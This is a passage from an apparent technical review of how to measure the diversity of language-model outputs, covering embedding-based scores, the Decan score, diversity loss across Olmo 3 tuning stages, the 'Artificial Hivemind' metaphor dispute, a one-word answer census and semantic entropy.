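All these tests treat diversity as a single quantity. EmbDivBench, the benchmark that Su and colleagues built to compare embedding-based scores, varies variety, balance and disparity separately. Each set contains 10,000 items, and each component has five levels:

- For variety, the number of categories rises from 10 to 50, with equal shares.
- For balance, there are always 50 categories, but their shares range from equal to heavily skewed. At the skewed end, one category has half the items and the next four have 30%.
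- For disparity, 50 equally common categories belong to between 10 and 50 broader groups. More groups put the categories further apart.

Su and colleagues built every sequence five times with different random seeds and computed the rank correlation between the score and the intended order. They did this with simulated items and with sentences from Wikipedia. The simulated items are random points in a 384-dimensional space, scattered around category centres. For the sentences, the category is the article's topic and the broader group is the topic's wider domain. In a hand check of 750 sentences, 17.9% did not fit their labelled topic, but the error rate was similar across levels, so it should not favour one end of the sequence.

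Su and colleagues counted a score as specific to one component if its correlation with that component was at least 0.9 and its correlations with the other two were between -0.2 and 0.2. None of the 21 scores qualified. For general use, a score needed a mean correlation of at least 0.9 with all three components and a standard deviation of at most 0.1 across seeds. Six scores met this standard on simulated data, but none did on Wikipedia text. Mean pairwise distance was one of the six, but its average correlation fell by about half on the Wikipedia text. Disparity was the hardest component to measure in both settings.

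Graph Entropy did best on text, with an average correlation of 0.88, ahead of Cluster Inertia (0.85), the Chamfer distance (0.82) and the Vendi Score (0.77). These results depend on the embedding model. Graph Entropy's correlation with disparity was 0.80 with the main model, MiniLM, but 0.50 with a larger one. Su and colleagues recommend Graph Entropy when no single component matters most, and they advise against mean pairwise distance altogether.

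That advice would be risky in an audit for severe mode collapse. Graph Entropy divides each text's distances to the others by their sum, calculates the entropy of the resulting shares, and adds up the results for all texts. Only the relative sizes of the distances matter, and the score is highest when they are all equal. Suppose 100 answers fall into four equal groups, with distances of 0.1 within a group and 1 between groups. Each answer contributes 4.42 to the score. If all 100 answers collapse into one group and stay 0.1 apart, each contributes ln 99 = 4.60, so the score rises even though mean pairwise distance falls from 0.78 to 0.10. EmbDivBench can't expose this problem because its sets all have at least ten categories.

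### What an embedding leaves out

The scores based on a style embedding did not reflect differences in topic because the embedding model was built to represent style independently of content. It gives similar vectors to two texts in the same style, whatever they are about. Every score that Su and colleagues tested is computed from the vectors alone, so changing the formula cannot recover a difference that the embedding has removed.

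The reverse should hold for an embedding trained on meaning. MiniLM's training brings sentences with similar meanings close together, even when they differ in tone or sentence structure. A tuned model that gave every answer in the same cheerful voice could therefore keep a high diversity score on such an embedding if its topics still varied. Su and colleagues did not test this, and in practice embeddings trained on meaning also react to wording, so they do not fully separate meaning from style. An audit of both viewpoints and style needs at least two embeddings, each tested on the kind of difference it is meant to detect.

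### How much earlier answers give away

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, avoid embeddings and use a base model as the measuring instrument. The model reads a prompt and several answers in a row. If the answers resemble one another, the earlier ones help it predict the next, and the next one becomes less surprising. Surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the text, divided by the text's length in bytes. The Decan score is

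Decan = C · aₙ, with C = 2^(−h)

where aₙ is the surprise of the last answer after all the others, averaged over random orders, and h is the average surprise of the answers when the model reads each one alone. The factor C is there to penalise gibberish, which stays surprising however much of it the model has read.

Of the McDiv tasks, Decan did best on sentence completion, where its best threshold classified 84.6% of sets correctly, compared with 89.7% for Sentence-BERT. Decan trailed Sentence-BERT on all nine tests with two classes, by 3.7% to 21% in relative terms. A larger scoring model did not close the gap in a preliminary comparison.

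Khoriaty and colleagues then applied the score to OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint from every training stage. They sampled ten answers per prompt and cut all the answers to a prompt to the same length. The averages fell at each stage:

| Stage | 150 general prompts | 39 prompts from a novelty test |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| After SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
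| After DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| After RLVR | 0.281 | 0.303 |

On the general prompts, about three quarters of the total fall happened during SFT, before any training on preference pairs. EAD and a Sentence-BERT score showed the same decline.

Part of such a fall can come from each answer becoming more predictable on its own, rather than from the answers becoming more alike. If the answers have nothing in common, the earlier ones don't help predict the later ones, so aₙ equals h and the score is h · 2^(−h). This score rises with h until h reaches about 1.44 bits per byte, and ordinary fluent text usually lies below that. If tuning lowered h from 1.0 to 0.7, the score would fall from 0.50 to 0.43 even though the answers still shared nothing. Khoriaty and colleagues recommend showing the whole curve of surprise from the first answer to the last, which can help separate the two causes. In the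 OLMo-2 data, the tuned models' curves lie below the base model's at every position from the second answer on.

They also report other weaknesses. The score depends on the scoring model and on the number of answers. They chose the formula after seeing results on the full benchmark by Tevet and Berant, so those figures may be too favourable. They dropped 111 of 300 prompts to match lengths. In a trial with artificial sets, a mixture of coherent and incoherent answers scored 0.41, while a coherent set with several distinct kinds of answer scored only 0.19.

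They also found that McDiv's paraphrased and diverse sets differ in more than diversity. Workers seem to have chosen their more specific or dramatic story endings to paraphrase, such as "He scored winner". In the subset matched for form, the first ending had a surprise of 1.15 bits per byte in a paraphrased set, against 0.98 in a diverse set. The factor C therefore gets some credit for detecting unusual endings.

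### Why the right order is not enough

These tests can justify rejecting a score or choosing one over another. A developer who cares about ideas has good reason to prefer Sentence-BERT distances to distinct-n, and an embedding that fails to order sets by the relevant kind of difference is unfit for the audit. But a certificate also requires a pass mark, and a rank correlation can't supply one because it ignores how far the score moves. For example, mean pairwise distance is 1 − 1/k for the k equal and fully distinct groups described earlier. It would rank sets with 10 to 50 such groups perfectly, but a drop from 50 groups to 40 lowers it by only 0.005, which sampling noise could easily hide. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark considers only the order of the sets.

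Tevet and Berant's classification tests use a threshold, but it separates sets of five ideas from sets that word one idea five ways. Few developers would accept a threshold that rules out only a collapse that large. Even then, the best threshold for Sentence-BERT misclassified 10% to 17% of McDiv sets, depending on the task. Averaging over hundreds of prompts would cancel random errors, but not a bias that affects every prompt, such as a tendency to score new wording as diversity. Developers would also need to calibrate the threshold for their embedding and kind of text.

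None of the tests checks whether a score detects the loss of rare categories after tuning. In EmbDivBench, the variety sequence uses categories of equal size, and the balance sequence keeps all 50 categories. In the traffic example, two rare viewpoints disappeared while the remaining three became more even, so variety fell as balance rose. Every score that responds strongly to one component in EmbDivBench also responds to at least one other, and the benchmark does not show which effect is larger when they oppose each other.

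The score that Ba and colleagues propose would fall with that loss, though a test on temperature can't show this. Its basic version connects all the texts with the shortest possible network of links, squares the length of each link, and takes a quarter of the sum. If answers with the same viewpoint are identical and different viewpoints lie 1 apart, the score falls from 1.0 to 0.5 when five viewpoints become three, provided that the reference sample contains all five. But a single irrelevant answer at a distance of 1.5 from the rest would add 0.56, which is more than the 0.5 lost.

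The OLMo-2 comparison uses a real model before and after tuning, but the ideas in the answers aren't labeled. It therefore can't show whether the scores fell because the model lost ideas, spread its answers less evenly across ideas, or wrote more uniform prose.

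## Olmo 3: word variety rises while meanings converge

EAD and an embedding score both fell on the OLMo-2 model that Khoriaty and colleagues sampled, but they moved in opposite directions on Olmo 3, the next generation of the family. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras measured Olmo 3 before and after each stage of tuning. On story prompts, EAD more than tripled while embedding distance fell by almost two thirds. A developer could use the same stories to claim a large gain or a large loss in diversity, depending on the metric.

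### Three training lines from one base model

The Olmo 3 release includes intermediate checkpoints as well as finished models, so outsiders can study each training stage separately. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes three lines of training that start from the same base model. The Think line goes through SFT, DPO and RLVR and produces a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The Instruct line goes through the same three stages but produces a model that answers directly. Its example answers come from a broad mix of sources, whereas Think learns from the reasoning of two other models. The RL-Zero line skips SFT and DPO and applies RLVR to the base model.

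Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters: the base model, three from Think, three from Instruct and six from RL-Zero. The 15 tasks include summarization, mathematics, programming, story writing and questions about values. Each task usually had 500 prompts, and they sampled 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. They scored only the answers, not the reasoning that precedes them.

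They measured diversity with EAD (averaged over sequences of one to five tokens), the mean cosine distance between Sentence-BERT embeddings, the Vendi Score, and a score based on entailment. The Vendi Score used the same embedding similarities as the mean distance, so agreement between those two is not independent confirmation.

On WritingPrompts, a collection of story prompts, the finished Think model had an EAD of 0.80, up from 0.23 for the base model. Its embedding distance was 0.20, down from 0.54. The same pattern appears in the averages over all tasks:

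| Checkpoint | EAD | Embedding distance | Vendi Score | Entailment-based score (12 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.42 | 0.323 | 3.44 | 1.03 |
| Think, after SFT | 0.55 | 0.120 | 1.84 | 0.95 |
| Think, after DPO | 0.60 | 0.104 | 1.74 | 0.96 |
| Think, final | 0.58 | 0.117 | 1.82 | 0.93 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 0.56 | 0.190 | 2.33 | 0.93 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.61 | 0.119 | 1.83 | 0.89 |
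| Instruct, final | 0.58 | 0.107 | 1.75 | 0.86 |

Embedding distance fell on all 15 tasks in both lines. EAD rose on ten and fell on the other five (one in summarisation, two in mathematics and two in programming).

### Why the scores might disagree

The simplest explanation is that the tuned models use more varied wording to express fewer ideas. If so, EAD can't show here whether tuning kept the model's range. Every tuned model passes any threshold low enough for the base model's stories, which score 0.23.

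But tuning may have raised EAD partly by reducing repetition within each answer. EAD pools the 16 answers to a prompt, so repetition within one answer lowers it, as does overlap between answers. Suppose 16 stories have no words in common, but each repeats one ten-word sentence ten times. The pool has 160 different words out of 1,600, so EAD is only about 0.1. Base models are prone to such loops, especially at low temperatures. When Karouzos and colleagues raised the base model's temperature to 1.0, its EAD on WritingPrompts rose to 0.36. They found that answer length doesn't explain the diversity results, but they measured diversity by embedding distance, so the finding doesn't settle whether length explains the EAD results.

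The fall in embedding distance could also overstate the loss of range. A base model often drifts off topic, and irrelevant or incoherent stories tend to be far apart in embedding space. An LLM judge preferred the final Think model's stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons, so some of the base model's distance of 0.54 may have come from poor stories. Neither score measures how many different usable plots a model produced.

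### Contradictions on questions about values

The entailment-based score gives a third result. For two sentences, a classifier estimates the probability that one entails the other and the probability that it contradicts the other. The score is

1 − average of [P(entailment) − P(contradiction)]

where the average covers all pairs of answers in both directions. It is 0 if the answers all entail one another, 1 if entailment and contradiction balance or are both absent, and above 1 if contradiction predominates. Karouzos and colleagues left out the programming tasks, where entailment makes little sense.

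On PRISM, a set of prompts from people in many countries, often about values and controversial topics, the base model scored 1.09. Think stayed above 1 at every stage and ended at 1.04, while Instruct ended at 0.95. On WildBench, a set of real users' requests, Think ended at 1.09, slightly above the base model's 1.06. Yet embedding distance on PRISM fell from 0.41 to 0.09 in both the Think and Instruct lines.

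Karouzos and colleagues doubt that Think's score can show that the model still expresses opposing views, because incoherent answers also contradict one another. The way they pair sentences adds another problem. The classifier was trained on single sentences, so they compare the first sentences of two answers, then the second sentences, and so on. If two answers make the same three points in a different order, most of the pairs will be unrelated sentences and the score will be close to 1. A score of 1.04 could come from a few real disagreements, many mismatched sentences, or both.

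### The choice of comparison checkpoint

SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity in Think and 38% in Instruct, measured by embedding distance. DPO removed another 4% and 23% of the base model's diversity, respectively. These are averages over tasks, and individual tasks could differ. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Instruct's distance fell from 0.172 to 0.105 after SFT, rose to 0.141 after DPO and fell to 0.078 after RLVR.

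Suppose an auditor accepts a loss of up to 20% and compares each model just before and just after DPO. Think passes because its average distance falls 14%, from 0.120 to 0.104, while Instruct fails because its distance falls 37%, from 0.190 to 0.119. But Think still has the lower distance after DPO, and it passes only because most of its loss came before DPO. Comparing Think after SFT with the finished Think model would show a loss of only about 2%.

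Such an audit can support the claim that DPO did little to narrow the model's range further, but not the claim that the finished model kept the base model's range. The developer therefore has to say which checkpoint the claim refers to.

Using the base model as the reference has its own problem, because a base model doesn't follow instructions and needs a different kind of prompt. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) leaves base models out of its comparison of stages for this reason. Its separate tests found that a base model's metaphors become more alike when the prompt imitates the opening of an assistant's reply. Part of the measured loss from SFT may therefore come from the change in prompting.

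RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's embedding distance on average, so reinforcement learning by itself doesn't have to reduce it much. But RL-Zero also improved much less. Its accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and its stories were about as good as the base model's. The result doesn't show that a developer could get a good assistant with reinforcement learning alone without narrowing its range.

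### Does the training data explain the difference?

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different paths of Think and Instruct to their data. They argue that imitating two related teachers limits Think to a narrow range of answers. By the time DPO starts, the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what the model already produces, so DPO has little variety left to remove. Instruct starts DPO with more variety, which DPO then sharply reduces. This explanation is plausible, but the two lines differ in more than the number of sources. For example, Think's training examples contain long passages of reasoning.

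*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) gives better evidence that the data matter, from a controlled experiment. The researchers trained an Olmo 7B base model on examples with several ways of reasoning. The model came to favour a few of these ways when the variety existed only across the dataset as a whole, but kept much more of the range when individual problems came with varied reasoning. Adding more teachers may therefore do little to preserve range if each prompt still has only one kind of answer.

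### Fewer errors or fewer correct answers?

Where a program could check the answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated embedding distance for all answers and again for the correct ones alone. The removal of errors can't explain a loss that also appears among correct answers. They report that the following shares of the loss persisted:

| Task | Share of the loss that persisted among correct answers |
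|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

The two programming figures need some caution. In the published scores for MBPP, the finished Instruct model's distance is 0.222 below the base model's for all answers and 0.138 below for correct ones, which implies a share of 62% rather than 38%. On HumanEval, the base model found a correct solution within 16 attempts for only 23 of the 164 problems (14%), while Instruct did so for 98%. The HumanEval figure therefore compares the base model's correct answers to a few problems, probably easy ones, with Instruct's correct answers to nearly all of them.

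Majority voting results suggest that the distance among correct answers in mathematics reflects something useful. In majority voting, the model answers a question 16 times and the most common answer is used. On algebra problems, a Think model with its reasoning suppressed and an RL-Zero model both got about 49% right on a single attempt. The RL-Zero model had about twice the embedding distance among its correct answers, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for the Think model. This comparison covers only one pair of models, which also differ in other ways.

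### Answers without visible reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues also suppressed Think's written reasoning to test whether the format was causing the narrowing. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93% to 75%, but embedding distance hardly changed, from 0.051 to 0.052. On PRISM, the distance rose from 0.091 to 0.102, still far below the base model's 0.408. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that changing the format at inference can't undo it.

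Summaries are an exception. Without reasoning, distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 on summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and it rose by 80% or more on two sets of news articles. The Reddit summaries also became much worse, with an LLM judge preferring them to human references in 12.5% of cases, down from 38.2%. The extra distance could therefore come from a wider choice of good summaries or from more varied mistakes.

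### Other temperatures, models and sizes

The low temperature could have exaggerated the contrast. For the base model, embedding distance was 11% lower at 0.6 than at 1.0, a small effect compared with the 62% loss in Think. Karouzos and colleagues did not repeat this check on the tuned models. Fortier and colleagues sampled tuned models at 1.0, using a different embedding model and 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts. For Olmo 3 7B, the mean distance was 0.210 after SFT, 0.178 after DPO and 0.169 after RLVR. Answers were already similar after SFT, and the later stages made them more so.

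Their word-based scores show variety falling, whereas EAD rose between the base model and the finished ones. Distinct-1 fell from 0.212 after SFT to 0.182 after RLVR, and self-BLEU rose, which also means less variety. Their comparison had no base model, and distinct-1 isn't corrected for length. Still, the claim that tuning increases word variety depends on the score and the starting checkpoint.

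How much of the loss occurs at each stage also varies by model. In Fortier and colleagues' data for Tülu 3 8B, another open model, DPO reduced the distance by about a third, from 0.294 to 0.198. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, on a story task with OLMo-2. SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5% in the 7B model, but in the 13B model DPO had the larger effect, at 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. The total loss may also depend on model size. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models lost more semantic diversity. The percentages for Olmo 3 7B therefore don't show how much diversity SFT or DPO removes in general.

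### No human labels to settle the dispute

Karouzos and colleagues had no human labels for the ideas in the answers, so they couldn't establish which score was most accurate. Human ratings of other answers give some indication of how far to trust an embedding. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three people rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning. The similarity of whole-answer embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.42 with these ratings. The correlation was 0.61 when the same embedding model was used to match the answers sentence by sentence, and 0.54 for the word-based BLEU.

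These correlations come from a small set of pairs and a different embedding model from the one used on Olmo 3. Still, they show that an embedding score designed to measure meaning isn't automatically preferable to a word-based one. Qiu and colleagues also found almost no relation between embedding similarity and ratings of form, such as layout and organisation. If that also holds for Sentence-BERT, shared layout probably explains little of the fall in distance on Olmo 3.

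Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can show that a distribution has narrowed but not which perspectives disappeared. On PRISM, Think's embedding distance fell by 78%. Someone would have to label the answers by viewpoint to find out how much of that drop came from lost viewpoints and how much from the loss of irrelevant replies.

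## Metaphors about time: a dispute over embedding similarity

Labels of this kind played a large part in a dispute over how alike chatbots' answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used embedding similarity to argue that models repeat themselves and one another on open-ended prompts. In September 2026, critics published a re-analysis based partly on answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. The critics found that answers expressing different ideas commonly have a similarity above 0.8, which the original paper had treated as evidence of repetition. But when they labelled the metaphors in the answers to one prompt, they found the models strongly concentrated on a single metaphor.

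### The evidence for a hivemind

Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4 models and used 100 of them as test prompts. The prompts include requests for a motto for a social media page, a tip for a teacher and a metaphor involving time. Three raters judged each of 100 prompts, and for 89% of the prompts a majority said that several answers could be equally good.

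More than 70 models answered each prompt 50 times. The researchers embedded the answers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and computed the average cosine similarity between two answers by the same model to the same prompt, which equals 1 minus the mean pairwise distance. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases for the 25 models in the main analysis, which are the strongest or largest of their families, and in about 70% of cases for the full list, which includes many small models. As a baseline, answers paired at random from the whole collection had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2.

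Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to a prompt and picked out the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average. If each model had kept to its own kind of answer, all 50 would have come from one model.

It is hard to say whether eight is a lot. The critics calculated that 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models, so eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing. Nobody has measured how many writers would appear in the top 50 if 25 people with different habits answered the same prompts.

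The paper's best-known example is the metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers' embeddings in two dimensions and saw two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### How similar are two different ideas?

The critics mainly object to the baseline. A motto about wealth and a tip for a teacher share neither topic nor vocabulary, so almost any two sensible answers to the same prompt will be more similar than those two are. A more demanding baseline is the similarity between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief.

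They built this baseline in two ways, using answers from 43 of the original models. For 15 prompts, the language model Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers each and assigned every answer to one core idea. For all 50 prompts in their data, a clustering algorithm grouped the embeddings, and the critics compared answers from different groups. The second method is partly circular, because it uses the embeddings to decide which answers differ, but the results were close:

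| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels from text) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different clusters (embeddings) | 0.72 | 32% |

A similarity of 0.8 is therefore very high for unrelated answers but not unusual for answers that express different ideas. The typical similarity between different ideas also depends heavily on the prompt. With the clustering method, it ranged from 0.26 on one prompt to 0.90 on another, so a single threshold can't mean the same thing on every prompt. Even within a prompt, similarity is only a rough guide to whether two answers share an idea. A pair with the same idea has a higher similarity than a pair with different ideas about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

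Some of the original effect remains. Jiang and colleagues report that 61.2% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8 even with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase diversity. This is roughly two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 61.2% describes answers from the same model, while the critics took their pairs from the pooled answers of 43 models, so most of those pairs presumably come from two different models. The 61.2% may also be a share of averages rather than of individual pairs, since the caption of the chart it comes from describes average similarities.

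The new baseline has a bias in each direction. It excludes every pair of answers that repeats an idea, but a group of people would repeat some ideas too, so similarity above it doesn't show that models repeat ideas more than people do. It also uses only model answers. If models share a style that makes even different ideas sound alike, the baseline already contains some of the sameness that Jiang and colleagues set out to measure.

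Even with a better baseline, any average distance also remains ambiguous, because one idea expressed in varied wording can score the same as two ideas expressed in uniform wording.

### One river and a long tail

The critics had Claude Fable 5 record everything that each answer compares time to. It read 2,150 answers from the original 43 models and 750 new ones from 15 models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A separate run of the same model, which was given only the text, relabelled 100 answers from each set. The two runs agreed on whether a river was present in all 100 of the original answers and 98 of the new ones. Because both labels come from one model, this check can't reveal errors that the model makes consistently.

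A river appears in 90.2% of the original answers and 80.5% of the new ones. Weaving, the theme of the supposed second cluster, appears in only 3.3% of the original answers. A two-dimensional plot of those embeddings could easily mislead, since it preserves only 18% of their variance. Counting clusters in the full embeddings can't replace labels either, because the count depends on the algorithm and its settings. On the original answers, three algorithms found 4, 5 and 42 clusters at their main settings, and some coarser settings gave exactly two.

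So the description of two clusters was wrong, but the labels don't make the models look more diverse, because one metaphor is far more common than any other. Jiang and colleagues had themselves warned that the contrast between river and weaver might oversimplify the answers and that embeddings might miss some kinds of creative variation.

The labels also show that an effective number can depend heavily on what is counted. Among the 617 new answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of comparisons is 1.86. For all 750 new answers it is 6.23, which suggests much more variety, but 132 of these answers list several metaphors, and each item counts separately.

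Most of the lists came from three Gemini models, and 26 of the 37 comparisons in the new set occur only in lists. In the original answers, one of the 43 models wrote long brainstorming lists. Removing it lowers the effective number from 7.11 to 2.05, so that model produced most of the apparent variety.

Leaving out the lists may understate the variety, because the models that write lists also vary their first choice more. The first metaphor was a river in only 34% of the lists. Counting only the first metaphor in every answer gives an effective number of about 2.6, based on the published counts. Someone who wants a choice of metaphors benefits from a list, so 6.23 is a reasonable measure of the variety across everything the models wrote, but a poor measure of how often two users would get different metaphors if each got one. If preference tuning taught a model to answer in lists, the variety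 across everything it wrote could rise sharply while the chance of two such users getting different metaphors stayed the same.

The models' metaphors about time also draw on unusually few ideas. The critics tested 12 topics, from friendship to food, and had Claude Fable 5 assign one idea to each of 100 answers per topic. The effective number of ideas ranged from 1.57 for "change" to 4.90 for "nature", and "time" was second lowest at 1.63. An audit based on the time prompt alone would exaggerate how narrow the models' metaphors are in general.

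### Rewording the prompt raises the score

Jiang and colleagues concluded from the min-p results that developers need to address the problem in training. They also argued that sampling methods rely too much on the user, who has to know which one to choose. The critics replied that one sampling method's failure is weak evidence about other remedies, especially since human ratings collected by min-p's own developers show no gain in diversity from it. They then tested changing the prompt, which requires no training.

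They compared the plain request "Write a metaphor about [topic]" with five rewordings. One told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery and avoiding clichés. Another told it to think of the metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. Each of the 15 models gave 50 answers to each wording for each topic.

One of their scores was effective rank, which measures how many directions a set of embeddings spreads in. It is the effective number for the shares pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλ, where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix.

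The poet prompt raised the average effective rank within a model from 17.4 to 28.9, where 49 is the maximum for 50 answers. When all the models' answers were pooled, effective rank rose from 43.7 to 120.2 and mean pairwise distance rose from 0.34 to 0.44. The answers to the poet prompt were about a quarter shorter, so longer answers can't explain these increases.

The number of ideas changed much less. The effective number of ideas, calculated from the labels, rose from 3.34 to 3.99, but the critics found no statistically significant change in any count of ideas. With only 12 topics, the test could easily have missed a modest improvement.

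The labels may also undercount ideas. The critics counted an idea only if at least 10 of the 100 answers expressed it, so no set could have more than ten ideas. Answers that fit none of the counted ideas went into an unclassified group, which grew from 20% under the plain prompt to around 40% under the two rewordings the critics labelled. Those answers could contain many new ideas, each too rare to count, or they could be odd variations with no clear idea. If they contain new ideas, the figure of 3.99 is too low.

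Under the poet prompt, the most common idea's share of the classified answers fell from 48% to 34%. Its share of all answers fell further, from 39% to 18%, but partly because more answers were unclassified. The poet prompt may therefore have increased the range of ideas, but the effective rank can't establish this, because new wording alone can raise it.

Effective rank is especially prone to this because it does not measure how large the differences between answers are. Multiplying every deviation from the mean by the same factor leaves the shares pᵢ unchanged. Suppose 25 identical answers express one idea and another 25 identical answers express an unrelated idea. The embeddings of these 50 answers vary along only one direction, so the effective rank is 1. If the 50 answers are slight paraphrases of one idea, and each differs equally from the others in a direction of its own, the effective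 rank is 49, however small the differences are.

The real answers under the plain prompt showed a similar pattern. Within models, "time" was the least diverse of the 12 topics by mean pairwise distance and the second least diverse by the labels, but the second most diverse by effective rank. Most answers stayed close to the river metaphor, with small deviations in many directions.

This is a serious problem for a certificate. Suppose a developer promises that a tuned model will keep at least 90% of the reference model's effective rank. The reference model scores 17.4 and the tuned model scores 12, so the tuned model fails. But if adding one sentence to the system prompt raises its score by two thirds, as the poet prompt did on average, the tuned model scores about 20 and passes, even though its weights haven't changed and the ideas it lost may still be missing.

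An auditor can prevent the most obvious abuse by using the same prompt for both models. But preference tuning can teach a model to write as if it had received such a prompt, with more unusual images and more varied phrasing. The score would then rise for the same reason, even with the prompt held fixed.

The poet prompt also tests only the steerable range, so the result doesn't show that the models offer this variety by default. Neither side shows which remedy works best, because Jiang and colleagues didn't test any change to training and the critics didn't measure the quality of the reworded metaphors.

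### How varied would people's answers be?

Neither paper includes answers from people. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so it could dominate the models' answers because their range collapsed or because they faithfully imitate what people write. The critics tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but left the submissions out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

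Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, partly got around this by using word norms from before chatbots existed. The census first appeared in July 2026, and by October it covered 105 models from more than 20 developers. Each model answered 96 prompts eight times. Almost all the prompts name a category with many valid one-word answers, such as "Name a tree." Parikh counted exact matches, so the results involve no embedding, similarity threshold or LLM judge.

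The models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked to "pick a word". In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the responses. These figures alone have the same weakness as the average similarities, because people might agree just as strongly.

For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models with published norms that record which example people gave first. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of these categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers, compared with 36% of people's. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' trees but only 31% of people's. For fruit, 14% of people said "orange", which appeared in 3 of 828 model answers. The clearest exception was countries, where 66% of people named the United States, evidently their own country, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada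 and others.

Pooling eight answers per model could distort this comparison, because each person contributed only one. Parikh therefore also gave each model a single vote, its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with a complete human distribution. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. Of the models' votes, 92% went to answers that at least one person had given, so the models' answers came from a small part of the human range.

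The comparison is not a matched experiment. The people were American students around 2004, and a broader group would probably have given more varied answers. They listed as many examples as they could, and the norms use the first one, whereas each model was asked for a single word. The shared categories also tend to have an obvious favourite. Answers also depend on wording, since "Name a gemstone" produced "diamond" 30% of the time, while "a precious stone", the wording in the human norms, produced it 88% of the time. Parikh used the norms' wording for this and five other categories, though with only 44 models.

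These results make it more likely that models are narrower than people, but they don't provide a human baseline for metaphors. A person who names an oak without thinking may still write an original metaphor. An audit of metaphors would need people to answer the same prompt under the same instructions as the model, with some assurance that they wrote the answers themselves. It should also compare the model with many people rather than one, because a single model serves many users, and one person asked for a tree eight times might well say "oak" every time.

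Parikh also tested a request for originality by asking 44 models to name an "unusual fruit". The number of different answers rose to 12, from 4 for the plain request, but 44% of the answers were "durian" and 34% were "rambutan". The models had mostly switched from one set of common answers to another.

### What the dispute leaves open about preference tuning

Neither Jiang and colleagues nor their critics can say how much of the sameness comes from preference tuning, because they tested only finished assistants, not the base models or the checkpoints between training stages. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the pretraining data, the later training or something else.

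Parikh's census offers some evidence on this, from three open models with a checkpoint after each stage. Each checkpoint answered the 96 prompts 20 times. The table gives the average entropy of its answers in bits, where a lower figure means less variety:

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
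| Tülu 3 8B | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

Entropy fell most during SFT in all three models. DPO then reduced it by another 15% and 20% in the two Olmo models, but by only 2% in Tülu. As in other comparisons with a base model, part of the drop during SFT reflects learning to answer at all.

To separate this from a change in preferences, Parikh looked at the probabilities that the models assign to the six or so most popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. SFT did not raise that share. Much of the preference for answers like "oak" therefore seems to come from pretraining, and SFT makes the models act on it more consistently.

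The pattern was different for "serendipity". The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never chose it in 199 valid attempts to pick a word. After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%. Its share then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning, so in this case the preference stage reduced a tendency that SFT had introduced.

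## Factual questions: what semantic entropy says about a tuned model

Parikh could count answers by exact match because each was a single word. Models usually answer factual questions in sentences, so an auditor has to group the answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does. But disagreement among a model's answers to a factual question is often a sign of error, so the score is hard to interpret as evidence of range.

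### From ten answers to one number

Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to a question at temperature 1 and group those that entail each other, comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group. When the answers' probabilities aren't available, they use the share of the ten answers in each group instead.

TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, asks what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride to warn American colonists of approaching British troops. Suppose six of a model's ten answers give the popular misquotation, "The British are coming", three give "The Regulars are coming out", and one says that nobody recorded the words. The semantic entropy is

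−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90

It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10 = 2.30 if no two did.

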